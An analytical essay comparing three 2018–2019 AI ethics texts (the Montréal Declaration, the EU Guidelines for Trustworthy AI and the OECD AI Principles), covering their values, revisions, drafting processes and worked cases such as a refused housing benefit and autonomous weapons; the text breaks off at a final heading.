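# The Montréal Declaration, the EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI and the OECD AI Principles compared

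## What the three documents are

The Montréal Declaration, the EU Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI and the OECD AI Principles set out how people should build and use artificial intelligence (AI). All three came out between December 2018 and May 2019. A team of academics led by the Université de Montréal wrote the Declaration. A group of experts appointed by the European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), wrote the Guidelines. The Principles come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 member countries whose governments compare policies and agree on common standards. All three are soft law, meaning that they state how people or governments should act but no court can enforce them as such.

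The three documents belong to a wave of similar texts. According to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper published on the same day as the Guidelines, international discussion of AI ethics intensified after Japan put the subject high on the agenda of its G7 presidency in 2016. By early 2018 several lists of principles were in circulation. The Commission's AI strategy of 25 April 2018 named the draft principles of the Montréal Declaration among the "similar efforts" that should inspire the Guidelines, along with the Asilomar AI Principles and a ten-point list from UNI Global Union, an international trade union federation.

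### The Declaration

The Montréal Declaration (2018) came from a city that already had many AI researchers. Its credits list eighteen people, including Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the AI institute Mila, and Joëlle Pineau, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory in Montréal and taught at McGill University. On 3 November 2017 the Université de Montréal opened a process it calls co-construction, in which the public and interested groups discuss and amend a draft from researchers. The university and the Fonds de recherche du Québec, the province's research funding body, unveiled the result on 4 December 2018. Mila's notice, *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), ends by inviting all citizens to sign.

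The Montréal Declaration's preamble gives the reason for consulting the public. It identifies the first danger of AI as the illusion that people can master the future through calculation. It argues that numbers cannot determine what has moral value or what a society should want, so citizens have to choose the ends for which they accept the risks. The declaration therefore has three aims: an ethical framework for developing and deploying AI, a digital transition that benefits everyone, and a national and international forum for continuing the discussion.

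The Montréal Declaration is addressed to any person, organisation or company that wishes to take part in the responsible development of AI, including people who only want to contest a bad project or alert public opinion. It is also addressed to politicians, who are expected to set up a framework quickly and anticipate serious risks.

The Montréal Declaration has ten principles, each stated in one sentence and explained in four to ten numbered sub-clauses, 62 in all. A glossary explains terms such as "deep learning" and "filter bubble". According to a short guide before the principles, their order implies no ranking, though a reader may give one more weight than another if circumstances call for it. The guide also asks readers to interpret the principles consistently, so that each one applies only up to the point where another begins to apply. This is sensible, but the guide contains no procedure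 for deciding which principle yields when two conflict. The principles can also be translated into political language and interpreted legally. Separate recommendations cover algorithmic governance, digital literacy, the inclusion of diversity and ecological sustainability, and a six-part report documents the whole exercise.

### The Guidelines

The Guidelines originated in the Commission's strategy of April 2018, which aimed to increase technological and industrial capacity, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure "an appropriate ethical and legal framework". For the framework, the Commission promised draft ethics guidelines by the end of the year, with due regard to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and described them as a first step. It thought self-regulation could provide early benchmarks, but public authorities still had to keep the law in line with the same values.

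In June 2018, the European Commission appointed 52 people from academia, business and civil society to the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) (*Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance*, 2018). The group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) for comment on 18 December, two weeks after the launch in Montréal. It delivered a revised text in March 2019 and presented it on 8 April.

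The Commission gave two reasons for the Guidelines. It wanted to protect against algorithms that work from incomplete data, are tampered with by attackers or make wrong decisions. It also hoped that a reputation for trustworthy AI would give European companies a competitive advantage, much as a reputation for safe products had done. It wanted developers, suppliers and users of AI in the EU's internal market to apply the Guidelines, so that the same ethical expectations would hold in every member state. The Guidelines therefore have a narrower and more professional readership than the Declaration.

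The guidelines move from the abstract to the concrete. They define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, then set out four ethical principles, seven requirements that a system should meet, and an assessment list, which is a questionnaire an organisation can use to check its own system against the requirements. The European Commission's download page, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), also offers a companion paper in which the group defines AI. How strictly the requirements apply depends on what is at stake. In the Commission's example, a program that recommends an unsuitable book does far less harm than one that misdiagnoses a cancer, and may need less supervision.

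### The OECD Principles

The OECD held a forum on AI in 2016 and an international conference in 2017. In May 2018 its committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group to scope principles that would "foster trust in and adoption of AI". The committee approved a draft in March 2019. The OECD Council, the organisation's governing body, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) at a meeting of ministers on 22 May 2019. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. A month later, at their summit in Osaka, the G20 leaders welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it.

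Trust and adoption appear together throughout the text. The Council wanted a stable policy environment that would keep AI centred on people and preserve the economic incentive to innovate. The Commission expresses a similar concern with incentives when it discusses competitive advantage, but the Montréal preamble contains nothing comparable.

Strictly speaking, "the OECD Principles" are only half of the Recommendation. The Recommendation opens with a preamble and five definitions, followed by a section with five principles, which the Council considered relevant to everyone with a stake in AI. Another section contains five recommendations to governments, on research funding, infrastructure and data, regulation, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. It ends with instructions to the digital policy committee.

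The Council "recommends" that Adherents promote and implement the principles, and "calls on" AI actors to do the same according to their roles. An Adherent is a government, or the EU, that has accepted the Recommendation, whether or not it belongs to the OECD. AI actors are those who play an active part in a system's life, from design to retirement, including organisations that only deploy or operate one. Someone whose job application a system rejects is a stakeholder under these definitions but not an AI actor, and so has few tasks under the Recommendation.

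### From value to legal duty: the case of privacy

The three documents contain different kinds of statements, and a comparison that treats them alike will go wrong. A value names something worth protecting. A principle turns that value into a general instruction. An operational requirement specifies what a team must do or build, in enough detail for someone else to check. A legal duty is an instruction that a court or regulator can enforce against a particular person or organisation.

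The OECD Principles list privacy among the values that AI actors should respect, along with dignity, autonomy, fairness and several others. The bank can gather from the list that its customers' privacy matters, but not what to do when more data would make its credit decisions more accurate. The OECD prefers not to call any of this ethics. *Evolving with innovation* (2024), an article on the OECD's policy website, argues that ethics depend on values that change across cultures, and that specific terms such as "human-centred values" and "fairness" are clearer. The argument is not very convincing, since "human-centred values" are values too, and people disagree about fairness at least as much as about ethics.

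Under the third principle of the Montréal Declaration, privacy and intimacy "must be protected" from intrusion by AI systems and by systems that collect and store data. One of its eight sub-clauses adds that people must have extensive control over their personal data, and that access to a digital service must not depend on their giving up this control. The bank therefore should not require applicants to give up control of their data, but it still has to work out how much control is "extensive" when a credit decision requires some of that data.

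The Guidelines include privacy in a requirement on privacy and data governance. As the European Commission summarises it, an organisation must test and document its data sets and processes at each step, from planning through training to deployment, and must control who has access to the data. This also applies to systems the organisation bought from someone else. An auditor could check whether the organisation has these records.

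The legal duty comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which took effect in May 2018. It requires the bank to build data protection into its systems by design and by default. If a decision is based solely on automated processing, the applicant has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. People also have a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to such decisions at all. A rejected applicant can invoke these rights against the bank. The rights don't depend on the Guidelines, which, as the Commission pointed out, create no new legal obligations, although existing EU law already reflects several of their requirements.

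These kinds of statement are not sharply separated. Another privacy sub-clause in the Declaration says that AI systems should explicitly offer users the option to disconnect at regular intervals, which a tester could check quickly. The sub-clause next to it, on strict protection for "the intimacy of thoughts and emotions", can't be checked this way. The Declaration mostly uses "must" and the OECD Principles "should", but this doesn't help much in telling the kinds apart, because "must" in a text without legal force is only an emphatic "should".

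### What has changed since publication

The Montréal team described its text as an "open guidance document, to be revised and adapted" as knowledge and techniques evolve and users report their experience. There is no sign of a revision, however. In July 2026 the Montréal Declaration's website still carried the 2018 principles, with small differences that look like copying errors. Under the principle of autonomy, one sub-clause appears twice, and the sub-clause that forbids public institutions from using AI to promote or discredit a particular conception of the good life is missing. In the preamble, the paragraph that compares the principles to points on a moral compass has been replaced by a repeat of the paragraph before it.

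Activity around the text continued. The site offers translations and an activity report for 2018 to 2022. In a French-language study on the site of the Montréal Declaration (2024), a researcher set out to ask signatory organisations how they dealt with the text's notion of responsibility, and then to look for ways to increase its impact. The wording is dated, though. The glossary illustrates machine learning with victories at Go and the video game Dota 2, and explains image generation through generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks compete. It has no entry for the large language models behind today's chatbots, although one sub-clause provides that users should be able to tell a chatbot from a person.

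The Guidelines' assessment list has been revised, but their main text has not. From 26 June to 1 December 2019, organisations tried out the list and gave feedback through an open survey, in-depth interviews and an online forum. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The expert group presented the final list on 17 July 2020, as a document and a prototype web tool. The Commission had announced in April 2019 that the group would "review and update the guidelines" themselves early in 2020, but the text on the Commission's page is still that of 8 April 2019. The group's mandate ended in July 2020, as the Commission notes, and since then the Guidelines have had no standing body that could amend them.

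Only the OECD has changed its principles, and it has done so twice. On 8 November 2023 the Council replaced the definition of an AI system. The new definition describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", which can influence physical or virtual environments. The word "content" makes clear that the definition covers generative AI. A system's objectives may now be explicit or implicit, which fits systems that learn their goals from training data. The definition also allows for systems that keep adapting after deployment. The change matters because lawmakers borrow the wording. The OECD counts the EU, the Council of Europe, Japan and the United States among the jurisdictions that have used its definitions in legislation or regulation.

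The changes of 3 May 2024 went wider. They followed a report to the Council on the first five years, which found the Recommendation still relevant but in need of clearer provisions and an update for generative AI. The OECD lists the main additions:

- AI actors should address misinformation and disinformation that AI amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression.
- Their safeguards should cover uses outside a system's intended purpose, as well as misuse, whether intentional or not.
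- If a system risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, people should be able to override it, repair it or shut it down safely.
- Environmental sustainability now appears by name among the aims of the opening principle.

The Council also specified in more detail what AI actors should disclose about their systems, asked them to co-operate with suppliers and users on managing risk, and urged governments to make their AI rules work together across borders. It moved the provisions on traceability and risk management to the accountability principle. Some of the new wording is weak even for a non-binding text. Systems should have override mechanisms "as appropriate", and mechanisms to protect the integrity of information "where technically feasible".

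As of September 2026, the official text listed no changes after the May 2024 revision. The digital policy committee must report to the Council again within five years of that revision, by 2029.

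## Which values they share and where they differ

The three lists cover much the same subjects. The comparison follows the order of the Montréal Declaration because it has the most principles. The EU expert group itself linked each of its seven requirements to one or two of its four principles. For the OECD Principles, the comparison gives the 2019 wording first, then what the Council added or moved in 2024.

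| Declaration | Guidelines: principle | Guidelines: requirement | OECD Principles, 2019 | OECD changes, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Well-being | Prevention of harm; fairness | Societal and environmental well-being | 1.1 Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | None |
| 2. Respect for autonomy | Respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight | 1.2 Human-centred values and fairness (freedom, dignity, autonomy) | Misinformation; misuse |
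| 3. Privacy and intimacy | Prevention of harm | Privacy and data governance | 1.2 (privacy and data protection) | "Privacy" now in the heading |
| 4. Solidarity | No direct match | Societal and environmental well-being (social relationships) | No direct match | None |
| 5. Democratic participation | Explicability | Transparency | 1.3 Transparency and explainability | Capabilities and limitations; data sources; "where feasible and useful" |
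| 6. Equity | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 1.1 (reducing inequalities); 1.2 (fairness, social justice) | None |
| 7. Diversity inclusion | Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 1.1 (under-represented populations); 1.2 (diversity) | None |
| 8. Prudence | Prevention of harm | Technical robustness and safety | 1.4 Robustness, security and safety | Override, repair and shutdown; information integrity |
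| 9. Responsibility | Fairness; respect for human autonomy | Accountability; human agency and oversight | 1.5 Accountability; 1.2 (human determination) | Traceability and risk management, moved from 1.4; business conduct |
| 10. Sustainable development | Prevention of harm; fairness | Societal and environmental well-being | 1.1 (protecting natural environments) | "Environmental sustainability" by name |

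Most values correspond fairly well across the three texts. The exception is solidarity, which in the Montréal Declaration covers human relationships, care and the sharing of risk. Neither of the other texts has a principle for it. Elsewhere, the texts address the same subject for different purposes. For example, the Declaration puts explanation under democratic participation, alongside public scrutiny and control of AI, while the OECD Principles put it under transparency, in keeping with their aim of encouraging trust in AI and its adoption.

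### What surveys of guidelines can show

This overlap was typical of the period. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, sorted the content of 84 documents under eleven principles. Their collection includes the Declaration and the Guidelines but no OECD text. Transparency appears in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (doing no harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. The Declaration, the Guidelines and the OECD Principles contain all five. They differ more on the rarer principles. Sustainability appears in 14 of the 84 documents and solidarity in six, and the Declaration has a full principle for each.

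In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019), Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls reduced 47 principles from only six documents, including an early draft of the Montréal Declaration, to five. Four come from medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice). The fifth is explicability, by which they mean both knowing how a system works and knowing who is responsible for it. The Guidelines include all of these as principles except beneficence, or doing good, which appears mainly in the requirement on societal and environmental well-being. The Montréal draft was also one of the models for the Guidelines, so this match is weaker evidence of consensus than it would be between independent documents.

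*Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) reviewed 200 documents. According to Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, a summary of that review, most of them included privacy, transparency and accountability among their values, while very few included truthfulness, intellectual property or children's rights. The Declaration already had a clause against using AI to spread lies (2.5). The OECD added references to misinformation and intellectual property to its Principles in 2024. Of the three documents, only the Guidelines mention children by name, as one of the vulnerable groups that deserve particular attention.

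Counting how many documents mention a principle doesn't show whether they mean the same thing by it. Jobin and colleagues grouped equality, diversity, access, non-discrimination, redress and a dozen other terms under "justice and fairness", so a document about biased training data and one about the right to appeal both add one to the total. They found that documents using the same word differed on what it means, why it matters, whom it concerns and how to put it into practice. Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, in *Mapping AI Ethics* (2024), point out that surveys also differ on which principle is most common, with some finding transparency and others privacy. In their own analysis of the vocabulary of 436 documents, terms for fairness and bias appear in 48 per cent of the corpus, while "XAI", short for explainable AI, and the names of two common explanation techniques appear in 4 per cent.

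When the texts use the same word, it shows that their drafters thought the subject belonged on the list. By 2019, a text that didn't mention transparency or privacy would have looked incomplete. Texts that use the same word could still lead to different decisions about a particular system, depending on their clauses.

### Explanation

The Montréal Declaration sets two standards of explanation for decisions that affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation. Clause 5.1 requires the decision-making process to be intelligible to its creators. A system is intelligible if a person with the necessary knowledge can understand its mathematical model and the processes that determine it. Clause 5.2 requires the decision to be justifiable in terms that users and affected people understand, and in the form we would expect from a human making the same kind of decision. A decision is justifiable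 if non-trivial reasons motivate it and these reasons can be communicated in natural language.

The distinction is useful because a system can meet one standard and fail the other. An engineer can read a simple loan-scoring table line by line, but if the table deducts points for a postcode only because of a past correlation, the bank may have no reason it would be willing to state in a letter. A large neural network can produce a fluent paragraph of reasons even though its makers cannot trace how it reached the decision. Under the glossary, those reasons count only if they actually motivated the decision, and the makers cannot check this because the network is not intelligible.

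"Explicability" in the Guidelines calls for open processes, clear communication about a system's capabilities and purpose, and decisions that can be explained, as far as possible, to the people affected. The expert group conceded that it is not always possible to explain why a "black box" system produced a particular output. In those cases, traceability, audits and communication about the system's capabilities may have to suffice. How much explanation people are owed depends on the context and on how serious an error would be. The Declaration makes no exception for black boxes. Read literally, its requirement that systems making important decisions be intelligible to their creators (clause 5.1) would keep much of deep learning out of those decisions. That would be an odd result for a team that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, so perhaps the clause means only that creators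 should understand the general design.

Under the 2019 OECD Principles, people affected by an AI system should be able to understand its outcome, and those it harmed should be able to challenge the outcome using "plain and easy-to-understand information" about the factors and logic behind it. The 2024 text moves the plain information to the provision on understanding and requires it only "where feasible and useful". For challenges, it now requires only information that makes them possible. This gives people with complaints less to rely on, although the 2019 requirements were also qualified, since all the information had to be "appropriate to the context" and consistent with the state of the art. The revision also added data sources and a system's limitations to what AI actors should disclose.

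### Well-being and sustainability

The Montréal Declaration's first principle is that AI must allow the well-being "of all sentient beings" to grow. Only one of the documents that Jobin and colleagues surveyed names "all sentient creatures" as those who should benefit.

The three documents differ on how much animal welfare counts. Suppose a camera system lets a poultry farm keep more hens in each shed, which benefits the farmer and the customers but makes the hens suffer. Under the Declaration, the hens' suffering counts directly against the system. The OECD Principles aim at good outcomes for "people and the planet", which does not cover individual hens. The Guidelines fall in between, giving the hens some protection from harm without treating AI as existing for their benefit. They call their approach human-centric, but their principle of preventing harm includes consideration for the environment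 and all living beings, and their requirement on societal well-being counts other sentient beings among the stakeholders.

The Declaration doesn't take its concern for sentient beings very far. Its preamble starts from the human wish to grow and fulfil one's potential, and only one sub-clause of the well-being principle mentions other sentient beings. Clause 1.4 also allows a system to cause ill-being if it achieves a higher well-being than is otherwise possible. The clause doesn't specify whether the beings harmed must also be the ones who benefit, so the farmer could try to rely on it.

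The Declaration is stricter on the environment, at least in its definitions. It defines "strong" sustainability as keeping resource use and emissions within the planet's limits, without using artificial capital to make up for lost nature. Under this definition, economic growth could not justify a data centre that drains a wetland. The 2019 OECD Principles mention protecting natural environments in the same sentence as inclusive growth but give no rule for choosing between them. The 2024 revision added the words "environmental sustainability" without defining them. The Guidelines call for assessing the whole supply chain, including the energy that training consumes, and for choosing less harmful options.

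However, the Declaration's sub-clauses are weaker than its definition. They require hardware to "aim for" the greatest energy efficiency and the least waste, but none caps total consumption. This matters because greater efficiency can increase use so much that the total burden grows, which the glossary calls the "rebound effect".

### Responsibility

Surprisingly, clause 9.5 of the Montréal Declaration states that when an AI system causes harm, it is not reasonable to blame the people who developed or used it if the system is proven to be reliable and was used as intended. There is some sense in this, since a doctor who relies on a well-tested diagnostic tool and misses one rare tumour may have done nothing wrong.

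The Montréal Declaration sets a low bar for reliability, which its glossary defines as a probability of success between 51 and 100 per cent. By that definition, a tool that fails 49 patients in 100 is reliable, and nobody is to blame for the failures. This is very unlikely to be the intended meaning, since clause 8.3 requires "strict" reliability before a system reaches the market, but the Declaration gives no figure for that standard. Under clause 9.1, only human beings can be responsible for decisions based on an AI system's recommendations. Together, these provisions can leave no one responsible for a harm.

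Under the OECD Principles, AI actors are accountable for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles, according to their role, the context and the state of the art. A good reliability record does not exempt them, so the manufacturer of the diagnostic tool would still have to show how it managed the risk of missed tumours. The patient, however, gets only information with which to challenge the result.

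Only the EU Guidelines provide for redress. When a system has an unjust adverse impact, people should have accessible ways to obtain adequate redress, and the organisation accountable for the decision must be identifiable. A patient harmed by such a system, for example, would not have to show that the doctor deserves blame. The Montréal Declaration has no clause on compensation. Read generously, its clause 4.6, on a more equitable and mutual distribution of risks, could perhaps support a no-fault compensation fund for victims.

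### What only one text covers

Several of the Declaration's unusual clauses concern economic power. Clause 7.6 calls for enough variety in each category of service to prevent de facto monopolies. Under clause 6.5, society should recognise what users do online as labour that creates value, though it does not specify whether recognition means payment. Clause 6.7 supports algorithms held in common and the open data needed to train them. The OECD text mentions competition as something that AI affects and that governments should encourage, while the Guidelines barely discuss the subject.

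The Guidelines are stronger on auditing and accessibility. They call for auditability, which means that internal and external auditors can assess a system's algorithms, data and design process, with independent audits where fundamental rights are at stake. The Declaration's nearest equivalent, clause 5.3, gives public authorities and stakeholders access to the code. The code may reveal little about a trained model, because much of the model's behaviour comes from the data. The Guidelines also call for universal design, so that people can use a system whatever their age, gender or abilities. Neither the Declaration nor the OECD Principles mention disability by name.

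The half of the OECD Recommendation addressed to governments covers investment and labour-market policy. It recommends public funding for research and open datasets, and mechanisms such as data trusts for sharing data lawfully. It also recommends that workers displaced by AI have training throughout their working lives, social protection and access to new jobs. The Montréal Declaration warns of disruption to the job market in its preamble, but its principles offer little to someone who has lost a job. Clause 4.3, the one that deals directly with replacing people, covers only duties that require good human relationships, such as care.

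### When principles conflict

Jobin and colleagues describe a practical conflict between removing bias, which may require ever larger and more diverse datasets, and protecting privacy and autonomy, which requires giving people more control over their data. Suppose a company builds a tool to detect skin cancer but has too few images of dark skin. It could take more images from hospital files without asking the patients, or sell a tool that works badly for people with dark skin.

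In the Montréal Declaration, clause 6.1, on discrimination, can conflict with clause 3.6, on control over personal data. The Declaration's reading guide gives no order of priority, so a company applying both clauses has to decide where the boundary between them lies. The OECD Recommendation describes its principles as complementary and asks readers to consider them as a whole, but it doesn't help the company resolve such a conflict because it doesn't acknowledge that the principles can conflict.

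The Guidelines set out a procedure for trade-offs. The company should identify the interests at stake, assess each option for its risk to ethical principles and fundamental rights, record its choice with reasons, and keep the choice under review. Some rights, such as human dignity, cannot be traded off. If the company finds no ethically acceptable trade-off, the system should not proceed in that form, but the company could redesign it, for instance with images from volunteers. The procedure's weakness is that the company hoping to sell the tool also judges what is acceptable, unless an outside auditor reviews its reasons.

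### A refused welfare benefit

Imagine that a public agency's system refuses a woman's housing benefit because it infers from her electricity use that a second adult lives in her flat. The Montréal Declaration gives her a good deal to work with:

- Clause 3.1 protects personal spaces from digital evaluation, which puts the use of the electricity data itself in doubt.
- Under clause 9.2 a human being must take the final decision, freely and with the relevant information, "where time and circumstance permit". A benefit claim normally leaves time for this.
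- She should know that an AI system made or influenced the decision (5.8) and receive a justification she understands (5.2). "The system flagged your household" would not do, because a human official could not get away with it either.
- The agency's code must be open to everyone, unless its misuse would pose a serious danger (5.5), and citizens should be able to deliberate on the system's objectives and limits (5.6).

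No clause entitles her to have the refusal reviewed or reversed. If the system is reliable and the agency used it as intended, clause 9.5 also protects the officials from blame.

Under the Guidelines, the agency should assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it and test it for unfair bias, for example against people who work from home and use more electricity. The requirement on human agency includes the GDPR's right not to be subject to purely automated decisions. The woman can demand a suitable explanation, contest the refusal and seek redress. But the Guidelines don't require the agency to publish its code, so outsiders would find it harder to discover that the inference from electricity use is unreliable in general.

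Under the 2019 OECD Principles, she should know that she is dealing with an AI system and should get plain information about the factors and logic behind the outcome so that she can challenge it (1.3). The system should allow for human determination appropriate to the context (1.2), and the agency should keep records that let it answer her questions (1.4, now 1.5). Under the 2024 wording, the agency could argue that a plain account of the logic was not "feasible", but it would still owe her enough information to challenge the outcome. In this case, that information must surely include the electricity data.

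### A weapon that selects its targets

Clause 9.3 of the Montréal Declaration requires that human beings always make the decision to kill, and forbids them to transfer responsibility for it to an AI system. This applies to a drone that searches an area, selects people as targets and attacks them. Unlike clause 9.2, clause 9.3 has no exception for lack of time. Without it, people who used a reliable weapon as intended could claim under clause 9.5 that they deserved no blame, since a weapon is intended to kill.

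The clause is less clear about a drone that proposes targets for an officer to approve. An officer who has a few seconds for each name and nearly always agrees has still formally made the decision. Clause 9.2 requires a decision to be "free and informed", which suggests that this is not enough, but the Declaration doesn't specify how much time or knowledge the officer needs. It also doesn't settle whether a commander who sends a drone to attack anyone matching a description has decided to kill each person it finds.

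The Guidelines discuss lethal autonomous weapons among their examples of critical concerns, warning of an uncontrollable arms race and a near-total loss of human control. They support the European Parliament's resolution of 12 September 2018, which called for negotiations on a legally binding ban and identified target selection as a function that needs human control. The Guidelines' own principles and requirements do not include a ban.

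The OECD Principles do not mention weapons, which is understandable for an economic organisation, but their general clauses are a poor substitute for a rule on weapons. The requirements for human rights and human oversight in clause 1.2 count against a drone that selects its own targets. However, oversight need only be "appropriate to the context", and an army would argue that waiting for approval in combat would lead to deaths. Under clause 1.4, the operator should be able to override the drone or shut it down, and the system must function appropriately and pose no unreasonable safety risk. A drone that hits exactly the people it selects functions as designed, and the clause does not specify whether those people's safety counts.

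## How each document was written, and with whose say

Each document began as a draft by a small group of experts. The Montréal team took its draft to libraries and museums, the EU group opened an online consultation, and the OECD's experts passed their draft to government delegates.

### Montréal: seven values and a robot called Vigilo

Bengio's article *The Montréal Declaration* (2018), published days after the launch, dates the first draft to a forum at the Université de Montréal on 2 November 2017. The draft was based on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. The Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* credits these values to a group of experts in ethics, law, public policy and AI.

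The same page lists 15 deliberation workshops over three months, with more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, the philosopher who led the drafting, later told Canadian members of parliament about more than 20 events over eight months, some in Paris and Brussels, and an online consultation. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, he also put the number of participants at "more than 500".

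The Université de Montréal's *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)*, a dated list, shows more about who took part. The workshops began in February 2018 with about thirty students at a winter school. Eight "citizen cafés" followed in public libraries in Montréal, Laval, Sainte-Julie and Québec City, along with a day at a Québec City museum and a discussion at a Haitian community centre. Two sessions were part of a bachelor's course on ethics and internal security, so those participants came because it was their class. Other people answered an online questionnaire or sent in a written brief (Université de Montréal, 2018). In the autumn, after publishing the workshop results, the team held more sessions with arts organisations, with about 50 trade unionists and at the Canadian embassy's cultural centre in Paris.

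The workshops used scenarios, short stories about life with AI in 2025, on education, health, the smart city, justice and work. The Declaration's scientific directors first explained what AI is, which ethical issues it raises and what they expected of the participants. Groups of five to eight people then discussed a scenario with a facilitator. Finally, each group turned the problems it had found into recommendations for Québec.

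In one health scenario, an elderly woman called Soline lives at home with a robot, Vigilo, which prepares her pills, monitors her dementia and can hold a conversation. Her family can look up every interaction at any time. The group asked whether the robot would relieve her family and the medical staff of responsibility, and whether Soline really wanted her relatives to know everything about her. One proposal the group selected was that research programmes should support open-source algorithms to lower costs and increase transparency, which may be a good idea but doesn't address either question.

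In another scenario, a couple's smart refrigerator, watches and phones send data on their sleep and diet to their health insurer. The group wondered whether a dinner of burgers and fries would raise the premium. It asked for an overhaul of Québec's consumer protection law and for a right to configure connected devices. Stories like this let people without technical knowledge discuss AI through familiar subjects such as insurance, but whoever writes the story chooses the problem in advance.

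The final text kept five of the seven original values almost unchanged: well-being, autonomy, privacy (now with intimacy), democracy and responsibility. Equity and inclusion replaced justice. Knowledge was no longer a separate value, although digital literacy became the subject of a set of recommendations. The final text also added solidarity, caution and environmental sustainability.

It is hard to tell how much of the Declaration came from citizens. The university writes only that it was "enriched" following the process. Some clauses resemble what people discussed at the tables. Clause 6.7 supports algorithms held in common, much as the group discussing Soline proposed, and clause 4.3 limits the use of machines for care. But the team chose to write a scenario about a care robot, so the concern about care may have started with the team.

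The principle on sustainable development is even harder to credit to the workshops, because the environment was not one of their five themes. The team also consulted its own specialists, including a co-holder of a research chair on product life cycles and the academic director of an institute for sustainable development and the circular economy. These specialists are at least as likely a source of the principle as the library visitors. The workshops probably influenced the recommendations and some detailed clauses more than the list of ten principles, and a team of academics decided what to keep.

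### The EU: nine meetings and a public draft

The European Commission called for applications to its expert group in March 2018. *Potentialities and Margins for Improvement of the European AI Alliance* (Rugani, 2023) reports that nearly 500 people applied for what became 52 places. The fullest account of what followed is *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). Nathalie Smuha coordinated the group at the Commission, so she knew the process well but also had reason to defend it.

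According to Smuha, the 52 experts came from 28 countries, and 44 per cent were women. They met nine times between June 2018 and March 2019. They had six months to write a first draft and three more to revise it, while also preparing a second report, on policy and investment. Members of the group made some of the sharpest criticisms of this timetable.

The group's rules called for adoption by consensus, with a vote only if consensus failed. Any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did. Even so, the Guidelines state on their first page that members do not necessarily support every statement in them.

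The public could comment on the draft EU guidelines of 18 December 2018 for six weeks through the European AI Alliance, the Commission's online forum on AI. Commenters did not have to be members of the forum, and more than 500 responded. Representatives of the member states gave their views at a meeting on 22 January 2019. The group published the final text with a summary of the main comments and how it had dealt with them.

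In its draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI defined trustworthy AI by two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness, and grouped fundamental rights, regulation and ethical principles under the first. Commenters objected that this confused law with ethics, and some suspected an attempt to pass off voluntary ethics as a substitute for law. A small legal task force went through the text to distinguish the two, which is why the final definition lists "lawful" and "ethical" separately.

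Commenters also wanted to know what to do when principles conflict. The draft said there was "no set way" to deal with trade-offs and suggested involving an ethics expert. The final version sets out a procedure instead. The group also dropped the slogan "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" because people in Europe need the same protection from systems built elsewhere.

The group reduced the draft's ten requirements to seven and its five principles to four. It had taken the five principles from AI4People, a project whose lead author, Luciano Floridi, was also a member of the group. The group dropped the principle of beneficence, which Smuha lists among its most controversial points without explaining why it was removed.

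The longest dispute was over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that could learn any intellectual task a human can, and artificial moral agents, which would make their own moral judgments and act on them. Most members accepted that long-term risks matter, but they disagreed on whether AGI and artificial moral agents belonged among those risks, and were still arguing in the last hour of the last meeting before adoption. *No red lines*, a report by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members, adds that Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to leave if the section on long-term risks stayed in. The group removed the section and left a footnote stating that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic.

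### The OECD: experts first, then governments

Governments were involved in the OECD process from the start. Member countries and partners nominate the delegates who make up the organisation's digital policy committee, which formed an informal expert group in 2018, as the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024) explain. The group's chair, Wonki Min, was a vice-minister in South Korea and also chaired the committee that would receive the group's proposals.

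The OECD's list of participants has 55 names. Of these, 31 came with national delegations and two were European Commission officials. Four came from the OECD's business advisory body, two from its trade union counterpart, and two from a council of civil society groups. The invited experts included staff of OpenAI, DeepMind, MIT and Harvard.

The experts held four meetings between September 2018 and February 2019. They agreed on what an AI system is, described the stages of its life cycle and proposed principles. The digital policy committee then drafted the Recommendation from their final document, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March 2019. *What are the OECD Principles on AI?* (2019), from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, to which two of the experts belonged, also describes the experts' text as a proposal that the OECD reviewed and developed.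 In May, ministers adopted the Recommendation and 42 countries accepted it.

Those 42 countries differed slightly from the ones that had supplied experts. Russia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had people in the expert group but were not among the 42. Argentina, Brazil and Peru were among the 42, although the list of experts includes nobody from them.

The OECD and EU groups also shared members. Nozha Boujemaa, a research director at the French computing institute INRIA, co-led the OECD subgroup on the AI life cycle with a US official. Boujemaa also chaired the EU working group that drafted the Guidelines, according to slides that Metzinger (2019), a philosopher in the EU group, presented at the European Parliament. Smuha writes that several other experts sat in both groups, and finds it unsurprising that the two texts largely agree and both use the term "trustworthy AI".

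### What makes such a process legitimate

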